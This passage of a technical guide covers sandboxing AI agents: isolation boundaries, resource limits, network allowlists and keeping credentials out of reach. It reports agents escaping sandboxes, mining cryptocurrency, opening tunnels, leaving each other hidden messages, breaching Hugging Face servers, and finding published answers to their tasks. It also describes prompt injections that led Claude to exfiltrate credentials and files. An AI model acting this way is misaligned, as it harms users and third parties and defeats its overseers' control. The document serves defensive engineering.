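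FnCall reuses its containers and makes only a best effort to clean up between tasks, so one task could leave something behind for the next. This risk is reasonable when compiling contest solutions, but not when handling different customers' data.

DeepSeek has run 3,200 containers or 800 microVMs on one server. This works because the sandboxes spend most of their time waiting for the model to write the next command. About 90% of them used, on average, no more than 5% of the processor capacity they had requested. The servers average about 1.6 TB of memory, or roughly 0.5 GB per container and 2 GB per microVM at those densities. The fourfold difference doesn't reliably measure the extra resources a microVM needs, because the two backends run different tasks and Huang and colleagues describe the figures as observed operating points, not limits.

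MicroVMs use extra memory partly because the host and every guest can each keep a copy of the same file in memory, and because a guest doesn't automatically return memory it has finished using. Huang and colleagues tested a way for microVMs to share one copy of their read-only files, using a real training workload on servers with two 96-core AMD EPYC 9655 processors and 1.5 TB of memory. Sharing reduced peak memory use by 40.2%, though peak processor use rose from 26.5% to 41.4%.

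Loading software can affect running time more than starting the boundary does. In another test, Huang and colleagues started 8,192 containers across ten servers, inside virtual machines with 192 hardware threads and 512 GB of memory each. The tasks took more than 60 minutes to finish when every container downloaded its full image first, but about 35 minutes when containers fetched files only as they needed them. In the images they sampled, programs read only 4% to 13% of the data. A team that wants to save time may therefore gain more by changing how it loads images than by replacing microVMs with containers.

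DeepSeek runs its containers inside QEMU virtual machines rather than directly on the servers, so code that escapes from a container is still inside a virtual machine with its own kernel. However, many containers can share a virtual machine, and if one crashes the kernel, the others stop too. DeepSeek limits this by keeping different users' work apart, but fewer sandboxes then fit on each server.

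The DSec experiments measure speed and memory, not resistance to escape. DeepSeek bases its confidence in the boundaries on its experience running the platform, where agents kept finding new ways to interfere with it. Huang and colleagues say that their access controls don't protect against kernel bugs.

### Moving the supervisor out of reach

Most agent sandboxes have a supervisor that checks requests, holds credentials and records what the agent does. If the supervisor depends on the same kernel as the agent's sandbox, an agent that takes over that kernel can change the rules and delete the log. Airlock, which Abdollahi and colleagues published in November 2026, puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. The processor and its firmware protect their memory even from the host's operating system.

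The agent's virtual machine has no disk or network connection of its own. It has two virtual devices, one for files and one for connections, and both lead to the supervisor's virtual machine. If the agent takes over its own kernel and requests a file outside its permitted folders, the request still goes to the supervisor, which checks it against a policy that the agent can't change, refuses it and records the attempt. The firmware prevents the agent's virtual machine from sharing memory with the host, so the agent can't bypass the supervisor that way.

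The supervisor also sends its records to an external ledger that accepts new entries but doesn't change or delete old ones. If an attacker takes over the supervisor too, the entries already in the ledger survive. It sends file records every two seconds by default, so an attacker could destroy any it hasn't sent yet.

Airlock depends on a feature of Arm processors that no commercial chip had when Abdollahi and colleagues tested it, so they measured its speed on a small development board, the Radxa Rock 5B+, with software in place of the missing hardware. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol performed 12 tasks six times each. The average task took 85.7 seconds with the agent and supervisor in one virtual machine and 91.4 seconds with Airlock, which is 7% longer. In both setups, the agent spent most of the time waiting for the model. The time spent on the board itself rose by 33%, from 15.5 to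 20.7 seconds. Recording everything in the external ledger increased the average total to 95.0 seconds.

Data transfer between the agent and the supervisor was 51% to 70% slower than between two processes in one virtual machine, so tasks that move large files over the network would slow down more. Abdollahi and colleagues expect lower overhead on real hardware.

The argument that Airlock is secure is based on its design, since the evaluation tests functions and speed but includes no attacks. This argument assumes that the processor, the firmware and all the software in the supervisor's virtual machine, including a Linux kernel, can be trusted. The design doesn't cover physical attacks, attempts to make the system unavailable, or harmful use of a service that the policy allows. An agent working with a compromised host might also leak information through the timing of its actions.

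### Planning for a boundary to fail

Capable agents have got out of both containers and virtual machines, as Abdollahi and colleagues note. A developer should therefore plan for the chosen boundary to fail, and put a second one behind it. If $p_1$ is the chance that the inner boundary fails, and $p_{2|1}$ is the chance that the outer one then fails too, the chance of a complete escape is

$$P = p_1 \cdot p_{2|1}$$

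Suppose each boundary alone would fail in one session out of 100. If the failures are independent, both fail in one session out of 10,000. But if the same flaw defeats both, the chance that the second fails when the first does, $p_{2|1}$, is close to 1, and the chance of escape stays near one in 100. These numbers are invented, and a capable agent will look for weak points instead of failing at random, but the example shows why the layers should depend on different software. Landlock rules inside a container help against a careless command or a badly chosen setting, but add little against a flaw in the kernel that enforces both. DeepSeek's containers inside virtual machines are a better combination because the second boundary has a different kernel.

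A developer can also limit how long a successful attack lasts by giving every session a new sandbox and destroying it afterwards. This removes altered programs, hidden background processes and files that might influence the next session. Podala Narasimha warns that a shared sandbox can carry harmful content from one user to the next, and suggests keeping a pool of sandboxes ready so that users don't have to wait.

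A stateful session's sandbox has to last until the session ends. Half of DeepSeek's containers last more than 17 minutes and one in a hundred lasts more than three hours, which gives harmful code time to act. If a developer saves a sandbox after code has tampered with it, restoring it also restores the tampering. DeepSeek's agents build environments that other agents later use, so the platform removes leftover data before saving them. Destroying a sandbox has no effect on code that has already reached the host.

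Installing security patches quickly closes known flaws before more attackers use them. The patches have to cover every part the boundary depends on, including the host's kernel, the guest kernel, the virtual machine monitor and the firmware. Disposable sessions make some of this patching easier, because the next sandbox can start from an updated image. A new host kernel usually requires a restart, so the operator has to move or finish the sessions on that server first. Patching can't help with a flaw nobody has reported, and a fix may be incomplete. Developers who promptly installed LangChain's October 2023 fix were still exposed to the third flaw in PALChain.

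Code can do harm even inside a boundary that never fails. If a user gives the sandbox write access to a project folder, the code can delete everything in the folder without escaping. Its output can also do harm after leaving the sandbox. Wang and Zheng point out that Sandlock can restrict what a program can access, but not what it writes in the output it passes on, so a user may open a harmful file long after the sandbox that produced it is gone. Code in a microVM with no other controls can still send the user's files to another computer, or use the microVM's processors for work that nobody asked for.

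## Limiting computing power and detecting its misuse

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that its training servers were being used to mine cryptocurrency, which means doing large amounts of computation to earn digital money. Nobody had requested this work, and the team traced it to code that an AI agent had run.

### The ROME case

The team describes the incident in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report on an open agent model called ROME and the software used to train it. The report appeared on December 31, 2025, and the press began covering it in March 2026.

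Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a badly configured rule for outgoing traffic or an intruder, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. The team then compared the times of the alerts with its training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The team also found in the model's logs that the agent had started the steps that led to the traffic.

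The agent had opened a tunnel from a cloud server to an outside address, which could let someone get around the filter on incoming traffic. It had also used GPUs, the processors that do most of the computation in training, to mine cryptocurrency, which took capacity away from training and raised costs. Neither tunnelling nor mining was requested or needed for any task.

The team explains the actions it observed as "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization". It doesn't define "instrumental", which could mean that the agent mined because money would help it with a task, or only that mining was a by-product of training an agent to use tools freely. One way to investigate would be to check whether the mining episodes received higher rewards than others, but the account of the incident doesn't include this comparison.

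The team's account does not show what the agent was trying to achieve, but some press reports suggested a motive. The headline of Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) suggested that the agent escaped on purpose. The Cryptonomist (2026) suggested that the agent had concluded that more computing power and money would help it. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* described mining as a way to get a higher reward, but acknowledged that the trigger was unclear.

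It isn't certain that the agent was ROME. The passage comes from a section on training data and begins by describing how the team generated trajectories, which it did partly with stronger models such as Anthropic's Claude. The passage later mentions reinforcement learning, which points to ROME, but refers only to "the agent". A post on X attributed to Alibaba gave a milder version of events, in which a model investigating a server's abnormal processor use simulated a miner inside an isolated sandbox, with no outside effects. That account is hard to reconcile with a tunnel to an outside address.

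The team also doesn't report how often the agent mined, how many GPUs it used, for how long, whether it earned anything, or which control failed. The team's sandbox software, ROCK, could restrict each sandbox's network access and report its resource use, yet the first warning came from the cloud firewall. Whatever the cause, the agent's code could reach GPUs and outside addresses that its tasks didn't need.

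The team responded by changing the training data. It sorted the problems it found in its logs into three groups: harmful actions, failures to stay within human instructions, and behaviour that people can't reliably interpret or audit. It then built a system that plants hazards in ordinary tasks, for example by steering an agent that is editing code towards changing protected system files. It also produced examples of agents completing such tasks safely, for later training. Axios reports that the team also tightened the model's restrictions, but the paper's account of the incident describes no new limits on the sandbox.

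Developers can't rely on a model to refuse wasteful code. *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tests models with prompts for code that would exhaust an interpreter's processor time, memory or disk. According to *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of such tests, Chua tried 1,260 prompts on seven models from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI's o4-mini refused 7.1% of the risky requests and GPT-4.1 refused 0.5%. Refusals were rarer when the request seemed harmless. Newer models may refuse more often, but refusals don't help when a model uses up a machine's resources by accident.

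### Setting the limits

Linux sandboxes are usually limited with a control group, a set of processes whose combined resource use the kernel measures and restricts. Someone who mines cryptocurrency on another person's machine pays nothing to do so, which makes any income profit. A limit can still make that income too small to be worth the trouble, and blocking the network can eliminate it by preventing the mining program from submitting its results.

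Two published configurations set quite different limits. *AgentForge* (Kumar, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that fix software bugs and test every change in a new Docker container. Huang and colleagues give a sample session for DeepSeek's DSec platform.

| Limit | AgentForge | DSec sample session | What the limit doesn't stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor share | Half a processor | 4 cores | Slow mining over a long time or in many sessions |
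| Memory | 512 MB | 4,096 MB | Long calculations that need little memory |
| Number of processes | 64 | Not listed | A single process that never ends |
| Running time | 30 seconds per run | Not listed | Many short runs in a row |
| Idle time | Not needed, as each run gets a new container | 300 seconds | A program that stays busy |
| Disk and output | Not listed | Not listed | Wasted processor time or memory |
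| GPU | Not listed | None requested | Mining on ordinary processors |
| Network | None | Python package index allowed | Computation that wastes power without earning anything |
| Total across sessions | Not listed | Set separately for each project | Misuse that stays within the total |

A session that may use $c$ cores for $t$ seconds can use at most

$$c \times t$$

processor-seconds, where one processor-second is one core working at full speed for one second. In a minute, the DSec session could use 4 × 60 = 240 processor-seconds. AgentForge's share allows 0.5 × 60 = 30, an eighth as much, and only if one run follows another without a gap. A single AgentForge run ends after 30 seconds, so it can use no more than 15. If the tests fail, AgentForge repairs the code and runs it again up to three times, which brings the maximum for that round of testing to four runs and 60 processor-seconds.

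All 64 permitted processes share the same half a processor, so allowing that many doesn't multiply these figures. The limit is there to stop a program from starting copies of itself until the machine can't start anything else.

The DSec session's idle limit reclaims sandboxes that a user has forgotten, but it may do little to stop mining. If the timer counts from the last command, a background program could use four cores for up to 300 seconds, or 1,200 processor-seconds, before the sandbox closes, and the agent could reset the timer with a trivial command. If the timer counts from the last processor activity, continuous mining would keep resetting it. A DSec container that runs for three hours with four cores could use 12 core-hours. Only a limit on total running time or total processor time would prevent this.

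### Filling a disk by accident

One DeepSeek agent ran a standard command that prints the same line repeatedly until something stops it. DSec saves each command's output so that users can collect it later, and the saved output grew to tens of gigabytes. Huang and colleagues class this among the failures caused by ordinary commands and mistakes rather than attempts to do damage.

Most of the limits in the table would have done little to prevent this. The command is a single process, needs almost no memory and doesn't use the network. A limit on the files that a program creates may miss it too, because other software saved the output. The missing control was a limit on the output itself.

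A command that prints 100 MB a second produces 30 GB in five minutes. A 30-second time limit would cut this to 3 GB, which is still a lot if a thousand sandboxes do it at once. If the recorder stops at 1 MB and the software ends the command, the output stops after a hundredth of a second. Shortening only the text that the model receives would not help, because the full recording would still fill the disk.

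### GPUs and totals across sessions

A sandbox shouldn't have a GPU unless its task needs one. DeepSeek keeps its training code on trusted GPU servers and runs the agents' code elsewhere. The two sides can communicate only through one gateway, so code in a sandbox has no direct route to the training GPUs. For tasks that need a GPU, such as measuring the speed of GPU code, DeepSeek can divide the GPU into isolated parts and assign one to each task. It compiles the code on ordinary processors first, so that the task occupies the GPU for less time. An agent could still misuse its part of the GPU during the task.

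Limits on single sessions also do little to limit total use. A large DeepSeek job can request 32,000 sandboxes. If each used four cores, the job would need 128,000 cores, more than four times the roughly 30,000 in one unit of the platform. At half a processor each, as in AgentForge, the job would still take up more than half the unit.

DSec sets quotas for projects as well as limits for sandboxes. Users and agents with permission can create subprojects and pass on part of their quota. A subproject can't exceed its parent's limits, so an agent can't get more computing power by splitting its work among new subprojects. A quota doesn't show whether the work is legitimate, though, and one faulty session may use up capacity that the rest of the project needs.

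### What tight limits cost

A low limit can also stop useful work. Kumar and colleagues examined 30 tasks that AgentForge failed and attributed four of the failures to environment and tool problems, a category that includes test suites running longer than 30 seconds.

Memory limits are particularly hard to set because an agent's peak use depends on what its commands do. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured 144 runs of a coding agent on software tasks, 33 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the rest with GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to about 4 GB. The agent used little processor time, averaging 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM.

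The most extreme task used 264 MB of memory on average but peaked at 4,060 MB, which would barely fit in the DSec session. Such bursts last a second or two. Reserving enough memory for the peak leaves more than 90% of it unused most of the time, while a limit near the average would kill the program during the burst. With Haiku, about one test run in twenty raised memory use by 518 MB or more, which exceeds AgentForge's limit.

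Linux offers a soft memory limit, above which the kernel slows the program and tries to recover memory, and a hard limit, above which it kills processes. If it kills the agent's own program, the agent can lose all its progress. Memory can also build up when an agent repeats a failing test, so a limit that is high enough for the first attempt may be too low by the fifth. Such repeats happened at least three times in a row in 85% of the Haiku runs and 97% of the GLM runs.

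Zheng and colleagues propose setting limits for each tool call instead of for the whole container, and letting the agent declare what each call will need. In a preliminary test with several agents short of memory, this reduced a measure of the slowest response times for high-priority work by 29%. An agent running hostile code could declare more than it needs, so the developer still has to set a maximum.

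Processor limits can change a program's result as well as its speed. Operators often save money by promising sandboxes more processors in total than the machine has, as DeepSeek does. The saving can be large. *TideSand* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested three OpenAI models on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks, and found that sandbox processors and memory made up 16.4% of the total cost with GPT-6 Sol, 33.5% with GPT-6.1 Sol and 74.2% with GPT-6 Luna.

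If many sandboxes are busy at once, each gets less processor time than its limit allows. When an agent is trying to make a program faster, its timings may then reflect this shortage rather than the program's speed. In experiments, sharing processors this way raised some of the agents' final scores and lowered others, so a higher score didn't mean that the measurements were accurate.

TideSand avoids this by delaying a tool call until the machine has room for it. To the agent, the delay looks like a slow reply from the model, and the program runs at normal speed once it starts. The software reserves

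$$r = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } \hat d \ge L/2 \\ \max(\hat d, g) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

cores for each call, where $L$ is the sandbox's limit, $\hat d$ is its highest use in the last three demanding calls, and $g$ is its use between calls. With a limit of four cores, a call expected to use 1.2 cores gets a reservation of 1.2, assuming that $g$ is lower, and one expected to use 2.5 gets all four. The system completed 3.8 to 10 times as much work as one that reserved every sandbox's full allowance from start to finish. This protects honest programs from one another, but it would give a miner its reservation too.

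### Noticing misuse and stopping it

MITRE's *Resource Hijacking*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack methods, warns that preventive controls can't easily stop this kind of misuse because it relies on normal system features. MITRE recommends looking for programs that use a lot of processor time for long periods, keep connections open to outside addresses, or contact known mining pools, which combine the work of many cryptocurrency miners. Alibaba Cloud alerts customers to mining programs, contact with mining pools and visits to malicious domains.

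Heavy mining is fairly easy to notice because agents normally use little processor time. At Haiku's average of 13.2% of one core, an agent uses about 79 processor-seconds in ten minutes. A miner running on all four cores of the DSec session would use 2,400, about 30 times as much. A sandbox also usually does little while the model is writing, so steady processor use between tool calls is worth investigating, though it may come from a simulation or web server that the task needs.

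A cryptocurrency miner that uses only a tenth of a core would use 60 processor-seconds in ten minutes, less than the average Haiku agent. Running in 32,000 sandboxes, it would use 3,200 cores. Alerts on single sessions would miss this, so the operator also needs totals for each user and job, and a way to compare them with those of similar jobs. DSec counts running sandboxes by user and by task, which shows when someone starts an unusual number of them but not what each one is computing.

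A monitor that checks memory once a minute will miss most spikes in memory use that last only one or two seconds. Processor time is easier to track because the kernel keeps a running total, so even an occasional reading includes all the time used since the last one.

Like Airlock's supervisor, the monitor should run outside the sandbox and store its readings where the agent can't change them. Each record needs to include the session, the user, the task, and the start and end times of tool calls. The ROME team had to match the firewall's alerts to its training records by time. If an alert includes the session, the person who receives the alert can go straight to the code that ran.

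That person also needs the authority and the means to stop the session. Linux can freeze every process in a control group, which halts the work but keeps its memory for investigators. It can also kill the whole group at once, even if the processes are trying to start new ones. Freezing is better when the heavy use might be legitimate, because the session can resume without losing its work. An automatic rule can freeze a session that passes a fixed limit at night, and someone can decide in the morning whether to resume it.

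Stopping the mining program alone may not be enough, because another program may restart it. Alibaba Cloud advises removing both the miner and any backdoors that would bring it back. For a disposable sandbox, the simplest way is to save the logs and destroy the whole sandbox. The code can then no longer use the sandbox's processors, but destroying the sandbox can't recover a file or password that the code has already sent to another computer.

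## Restricting the network and keeping credentials out of reach

A program can leak a credential only if it can read the credential and has a path to the outside. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 where both were true. A researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a prompt that looked routine but also told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. Because the instruction came from the user, there was nothing unusual for the model's own defences to detect. Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have prevented the theft, by keeping the credentials file out of reach and blocking the outgoing request.

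Restricting the network and hiding credentials are both necessary. Without network access, code that can read a password can still print it, and the output goes to the model, into the conversation and often into a log. Hiding the password doesn't stop code with network access from sending away the user's files. A credential can also weaken the network restriction, because code with a token for a storage service can upload stolen data there. A thief who obtains a copy of a credential can use it from any computer, where none of the sandbox's limits apply.

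Podala Narasimha applies a rule of thumb that the programmer Simon Willison popularized and Meta later formalized. Serious harm usually requires a session that combines untrusted input, access to something sensitive, and a way to communicate externally or change something. A developer can limit the damage by removing any one of the three. An agent that answers customers' emails will always read untrusted text, so the developer has to restrict the secrets it can reach or the places it can send them.

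### From no network to open access

The safest choice is to give the sandbox no network access. This suits multiplication, competition math, simulations and the analysis of uploaded files, because everything the program needs is already in the sandbox. The usual obstacle is a missing library, which the developer can install before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, Codex cloud, the company's hosted coding agent, by default runs a set-up script with full internet access and then turns the internet off before the agent starts work.

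Turning off the sandbox's network may not stop all data from leaving. Anthropic's *Create and edit files with Claude* warns that connectors, which link Claude to outside services, keep working when the code has no network access. If a program prints a secret, the model could pass it on through a connector.

Coding tasks often need packages that nobody could list in advance. An operator can provide them through a package mirror, an internal server that keeps copies of published packages and fetches missing ones from the public registry. The sandbox contacts only the mirror. However, the packages are written by people the operator doesn't know, and some run code as soon as they are installed. The mirror is also connected to the internet, so a flaw in it can let code in the sandbox reach the internet too.

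A package mirror can cause problems even when it works as intended. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's agents used package services to find published code that already did what their task asked them to write. The agents didn't have to escape the sandbox, but their scores no longer showed whether they could solve the task themselves.

An allowlist of destinations suits tasks that need particular outside services, such as downloading a public data set or querying a company's sales system. A list of IP addresses goes out of date when a service changes its address, so Podala Narasimha recommends rules based on hostnames, such as `pypi.org`. Codex can also restrict the agent to the HTTP methods for reading (GET, HEAD and OPTIONS) and block those that upload or change data. This makes leaks harder but not impossible, because a program can include data in the URL it requests.

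Claude Code's sandbox sends traffic through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox and enforces the list of allowed domains. The built-in proxy checks the requested hostname but doesn't decrypt the traffic, so it can't identify which page or account the program is using on an approved site.

Open internet access is necessary only when nobody can name the sites in advance, as in broad web research. Anthropic calls it the riskiest setting in its apps. Open access is easier to justify if the sandbox contains no private files or credentials. The operator can still protect the internal network by blocking private addresses. *Configure the network egress jail* documents a version of Claude Code set up this way, so that a hijacked session can't reach laboratory equipment on the same network.

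### DeepSeek's rules for each task

DeepSeek's DSec platform sets network permissions for each task. In its sample session, the sandbox can reach the Python package index but not npm, the equivalent for JavaScript. A small program in the kernel checks the address, port and protocol of each sandbox's traffic against the task's allowlist and rejects anything not on it. DSec can change the list during a task, so an operator could allow downloads during setup and block them before the agent starts the problem. These rules are meant to block outside connections like those in the ROME case.

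The single gateway between DeepSeek's sandboxes and its training servers also protects credentials. Some sandboxes have internet access, so if they were connected directly to the training servers, code could look for keys on the training network and send them out. Every request to create a sandbox, run a command or collect output passes through the gateway, so a flaw in it could connect the sandboxes to the training network.

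### The defaults at OpenAI and Anthropic

The defaults vary even among one company's products. The table draws on the companies' documentation, including Anthropic's page on its code execution tool and OpenAI's *Shell*, which covers the containers developers can use through OpenAI's API.

| Product | Default network access | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, hosted containers | None | An administrator approves domains, and each request lists the ones it needs |
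| OpenAI Codex cloud | Full during set-up, none for the agent | A preset list, the user's own list, or all domains |
| Anthropic API, code execution tool | None | None listed |
| Claude apps, Free, Pro and Max plans | Approved package sources | Users can turn network access on or off |
| Claude apps, Team plan | Off in one passage, package managers in another | Off, package managers, chosen domains, or nearly all domains |
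| Claude apps, Enterprise plan | Off for new organisations | The same four levels as the Team plan |
| Claude Code, cloud sessions | A preset list of domains | Users can add domains |
| Claude Code, user's own computer | No sandbox | With the sandbox on, new domains need the user's approval |

In OpenAI's hosted containers, a request fails if it includes a domain outside the administrator's list, so a developer can allow fewer domains than the administrator does but not more. Anthropic's help page is inconsistent about the Team plan, so an owner has to check the actual setting.

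Some of the middle settings allow more than users might expect from their names. Codex's preset for common dependencies allows 71 domains, including github.com and gitlab.com, where anyone with an account can upload files. Anthropic's "package managers only" setting also allows GitHub. Anthropic notes that on a user's own computer, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules. A user who turns on the sandbox still has to check those rules.

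### Where credentials hide

A sandbox can contain credentials that the developer never meant to put there. The table lists common places where they are found and a published control for each. Kubernetes, which appears in one row, is a system that runs containers across a group of servers.

| Place | Why a credential may be there | Published control |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | Programs inherit these named values from the software that starts them | Store a placeholder and keep the real value outside the sandbox |
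| Mounted files | Home folders often contain cloud keys and login keys | Share only the folder that the task needs |
| Cloud metadata service | A cloud machine can request temporary credentials from a special address | Block that address range |
| Service-account token | Kubernetes normally gives containers a token for its own controls | Turn off the automatic token |
| Logs and saved output | Programs sometimes print the keys they use | Keep real keys out of the program, and restrict access to the logs |

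Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer. The virtual machine can access only the folder that the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. The user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the computer's own keychain, a protected password store. Anthropic also warns that an approved folder can contain a link to a location outside it, so the software has to follow the link before checking whether that location is allowed.

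Metadata services are easy to overlook because their address isn't on the public internet. The network jail described above blocks the range 169.254.0.0/16, which the major cloud providers use for metadata services. A rule that denies every unlisted destination also blocks them, as long as it applies to internal addresses.

If an agent needs a service-account token, Podala Narasimha recommends one that expires soon and works with only a single service. Kubernetes can also check the content of each requested change. In Podala Narasimha's example, it rejects any request from an agent's account to delete a running application or reduce it to zero copies. The server that receives the request enforces this rule, so it still applies if someone steals the token and uses it directly.

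Logs are harder to control because credentials often get into them by accident. The DeepSeek agents that searched logs for leftover answers could have found a password in the same way. An operator can block access to the logs inside the sandbox, as DeepSeek now does, but any copies that the logging software sends elsewhere also need protection.

### How a supervisor adds a credential

A placeholder is useful only if software outside the sandbox can replace it with the real credential. OpenShell, an open-source runtime for agents from the chipmaker NVIDIA, has a supervisor that does this. Abdollahi and colleagues use it in Airlock, which puts the supervisor in a separate, hardware-protected virtual machine. Suppose that an agent has to read sales records from a company's server:

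```python
import os, requests

key = os.environ["SALES_KEY"]
reply = requests.get("https://sales.example.com/records",
                     headers={"Authorization": "Bearer " + key})
print(reply.status_code, key)
```

The exchange has six steps:

1. Before the agent starts, the user gives the supervisor the real key and a policy that permits reading from `sales.example.com`. The agent's environment gets a fake key.
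2. The program above sends a request containing the fake key.
3. A small program in the sandbox, called a broker, intercepts the connection and passes it to the supervisor. The sandbox has no other route to the network.
4. The supervisor compares the destination and type of request with the policy, and refuses the request if they don't match.
5. If they do match, the supervisor opens its own connection to the sales server and replaces the fake key with the real one.
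6. The sales server replies to the supervisor, which passes the reply to the program.

The program prints 200, the HTTP status code for success, followed by the fake key. It has used the real key without having access to it. If the program sends the fake key to another address, the supervisor refuses the connection, and the key wouldn't work there anyway.

OpenAI's hosted containers offer a similar feature called domain secrets. The model and its code receive a name such as `$API_KEY`, and a separate process adds the real value only for approved destinations. Anthropic uses the method for code repositories. InfoQ (2025) reports that in Claude Code's web version, the sandbox holds a limited credential that works only with Anthropic's proxy. The proxy checks the requested action, for instance whether Claude is uploading changes to the permitted branch, then attaches the real token and forwards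 the request to GitHub.

The supervisor must read a request to replace the key in it, so the request can't be encrypted end to end between the program and the service. Because the supervisor can read everything the program sends and holds every real key, it is a valuable target. NVIDIA's documentation describes a version in which the supervisor runs inside the sandbox's workload and starts the agent with fewer permissions. In that version, code that takes over the whole workload might reach the keys. In Airlock, the code would also have to break into the supervisor's virtual machine.

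The real key can also come back in a reply. Abdollahi and colleagues warn that a service may repeat a request's headers, including the key, or redirect the request elsewhere. OpenAI's example sends a dummy secret to a test site that returns the headers it receives. Unless the software also filters replies, the program would receive the secret. Public-key credentials reduce this risk because the supervisor signs the request with a private key that it never sends.

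### Tokens that expire and do little

The supervisor keeps code from stealing a key, but not from using it for harmful requests that the policy permits. If the real key can delete sales records and the policy allows any type of request, the code can delete them while holding only a fake key. The real key should therefore allow no more than the task requires.

When an agent works for a user, Podala Narasimha proposes a token that identifies both of them. A service then permits only what both may do:

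$$P_{\text{request}} = P_{\text{user}} \cap P_{\text{agent}}$$

Suppose the user may read and change sales records, while the agent may read both sales and payroll records. Under the rule, the agent can read sales records for this user but can't change them or read payroll records. Without the rule, a user without access to payroll records could read them through the agent.

A token should also expire soon. If it lasts for a time $T$ and an attacker copies it at a random moment, it will work for another $T/2$ on average, or half an hour for a one-hour token. A short lifetime doesn't help if the attacker's code stays in the sandbox and can read each new token.

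Claude Cowork gives each session its own token, with fewer permissions than the user's credentials. Anthropic can revoke that token without logging the user out elsewhere. Separate tokens also make investigations easier, because investigators can trace a logged action to one session.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that OpenAI described as "highly isolated". The environment was supposed to allow network access only for installing packages through an internal mirror. OpenAI was testing how well the models could exploit security flaws, and had turned off some safeguards to measure their full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model used only inside the company. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

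The agents used flaws in the mirror to reach the internet and look for answers to the test. They found credentials that users of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had exposed online. Using these credentials and flaws in the platform, they ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets there, including credentials for the company's security monitoring.

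OpenAI's August technical report identifies several weaknesses. Many workloads used the same credential for the mirror. That credential let agents store files as well as install packages, so agents working on separate tasks could leave messages for one another without exploiting a flaw. Separate, read-only credentials would have prevented this use of the mirror, though the agents later found another way to exchange messages.

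The mirror also had access to the internet, so it gave the sandboxes an indirect connection even though OpenAI had blocked direct ones. A package mirror is therefore a weaker control than blocking all network access, especially when the code inside the sandbox may attack the mirror.

OpenAI had several warnings but didn't connect them:

- In May, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission.
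- On June 27, a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Staff traced this to the test and the mirror, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.
- On July 5, after the mirror had failed, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the messages or understand their importance.

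OpenAI rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the flaw it had found. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the next day agents reached the internet through a different flaw. Like LangChain's repeated repairs of PALChain, the fix closed a known route but left the underlying access in place.

Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on July 19, 11 days after the agents had regained internet access, and the company linked the two events on July 20. That day, it stopped the test and required a microVM for every workload in the affected environment. It also blocked all outgoing traffic at first, and later removed the mirror from the environment.

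As a lasting fix for the weaknesses it found, OpenAI no longer allows high-risk code direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies cached pages to tasks that need them. The sandbox and the surrounding servers have separate network controls, so a failure in one shouldn't open the network. OpenAI is also isolating or replacing the services that sandboxes share, and preventing workloads from changing their own network rules.

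OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' chains of thought to training and testing so that it can act on warnings sooner. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a serious sign, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI knew what to look for when it made that estimate, so the monitor may do less well against unfamiliar behaviour.

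This is mainly OpenAI's own account, although it had the security company CrowdStrike check key findings. The case doesn't show how often models in ordinary products would do the same, because these models were working on attack tasks without the usual safeguards. It is stronger evidence about the network controls, which should have held whatever the models tried. Many of the fixes were still in progress when OpenAI described them, so its report can't show how well they work.

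### Misuse of a permitted service

An allowlist can work as designed and still let data out. Claude Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers, so its allowlist included them. An outside researcher found that hidden instructions in a user's file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy approved the upload because it checked the destination but not the account. Anthropic then added a proxy that accepts requests to its servers only if they carry the session's own token.

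Anthropic now treats an approved domain as a "capability grant", because approving a domain approves everything a program can do there. The new proxy runs inside the virtual machine, where it can identify which requests come from the session, but code that took control of the machine could bypass it. Even a proxy in a safer place can't always detect misuse. If a task requires an agent to send emails, a harmful email uses the same server, account and type of request as a useful one.

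### What tighter rules cost

Tighter rules can also block legitimate work. OpenAI warns Codex users that finding the right domains to allow may take trial and error. Claude Science, Anthropic's research app, needs only a few domains for its own functions, but Anthropic lists a larger set for the packages and research data that its analysis code uses. If one of these domains is blocked, an analysis may fail even though its code is correct.

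Asking the user about each new connection avoids some of these failures, but people stop paying attention to the requests. Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission requests. A sandbox with fixed limits reduced requests by 84%, because Claude could work inside it without asking. A strict boundary can therefore save users time if it allows what the task needs.

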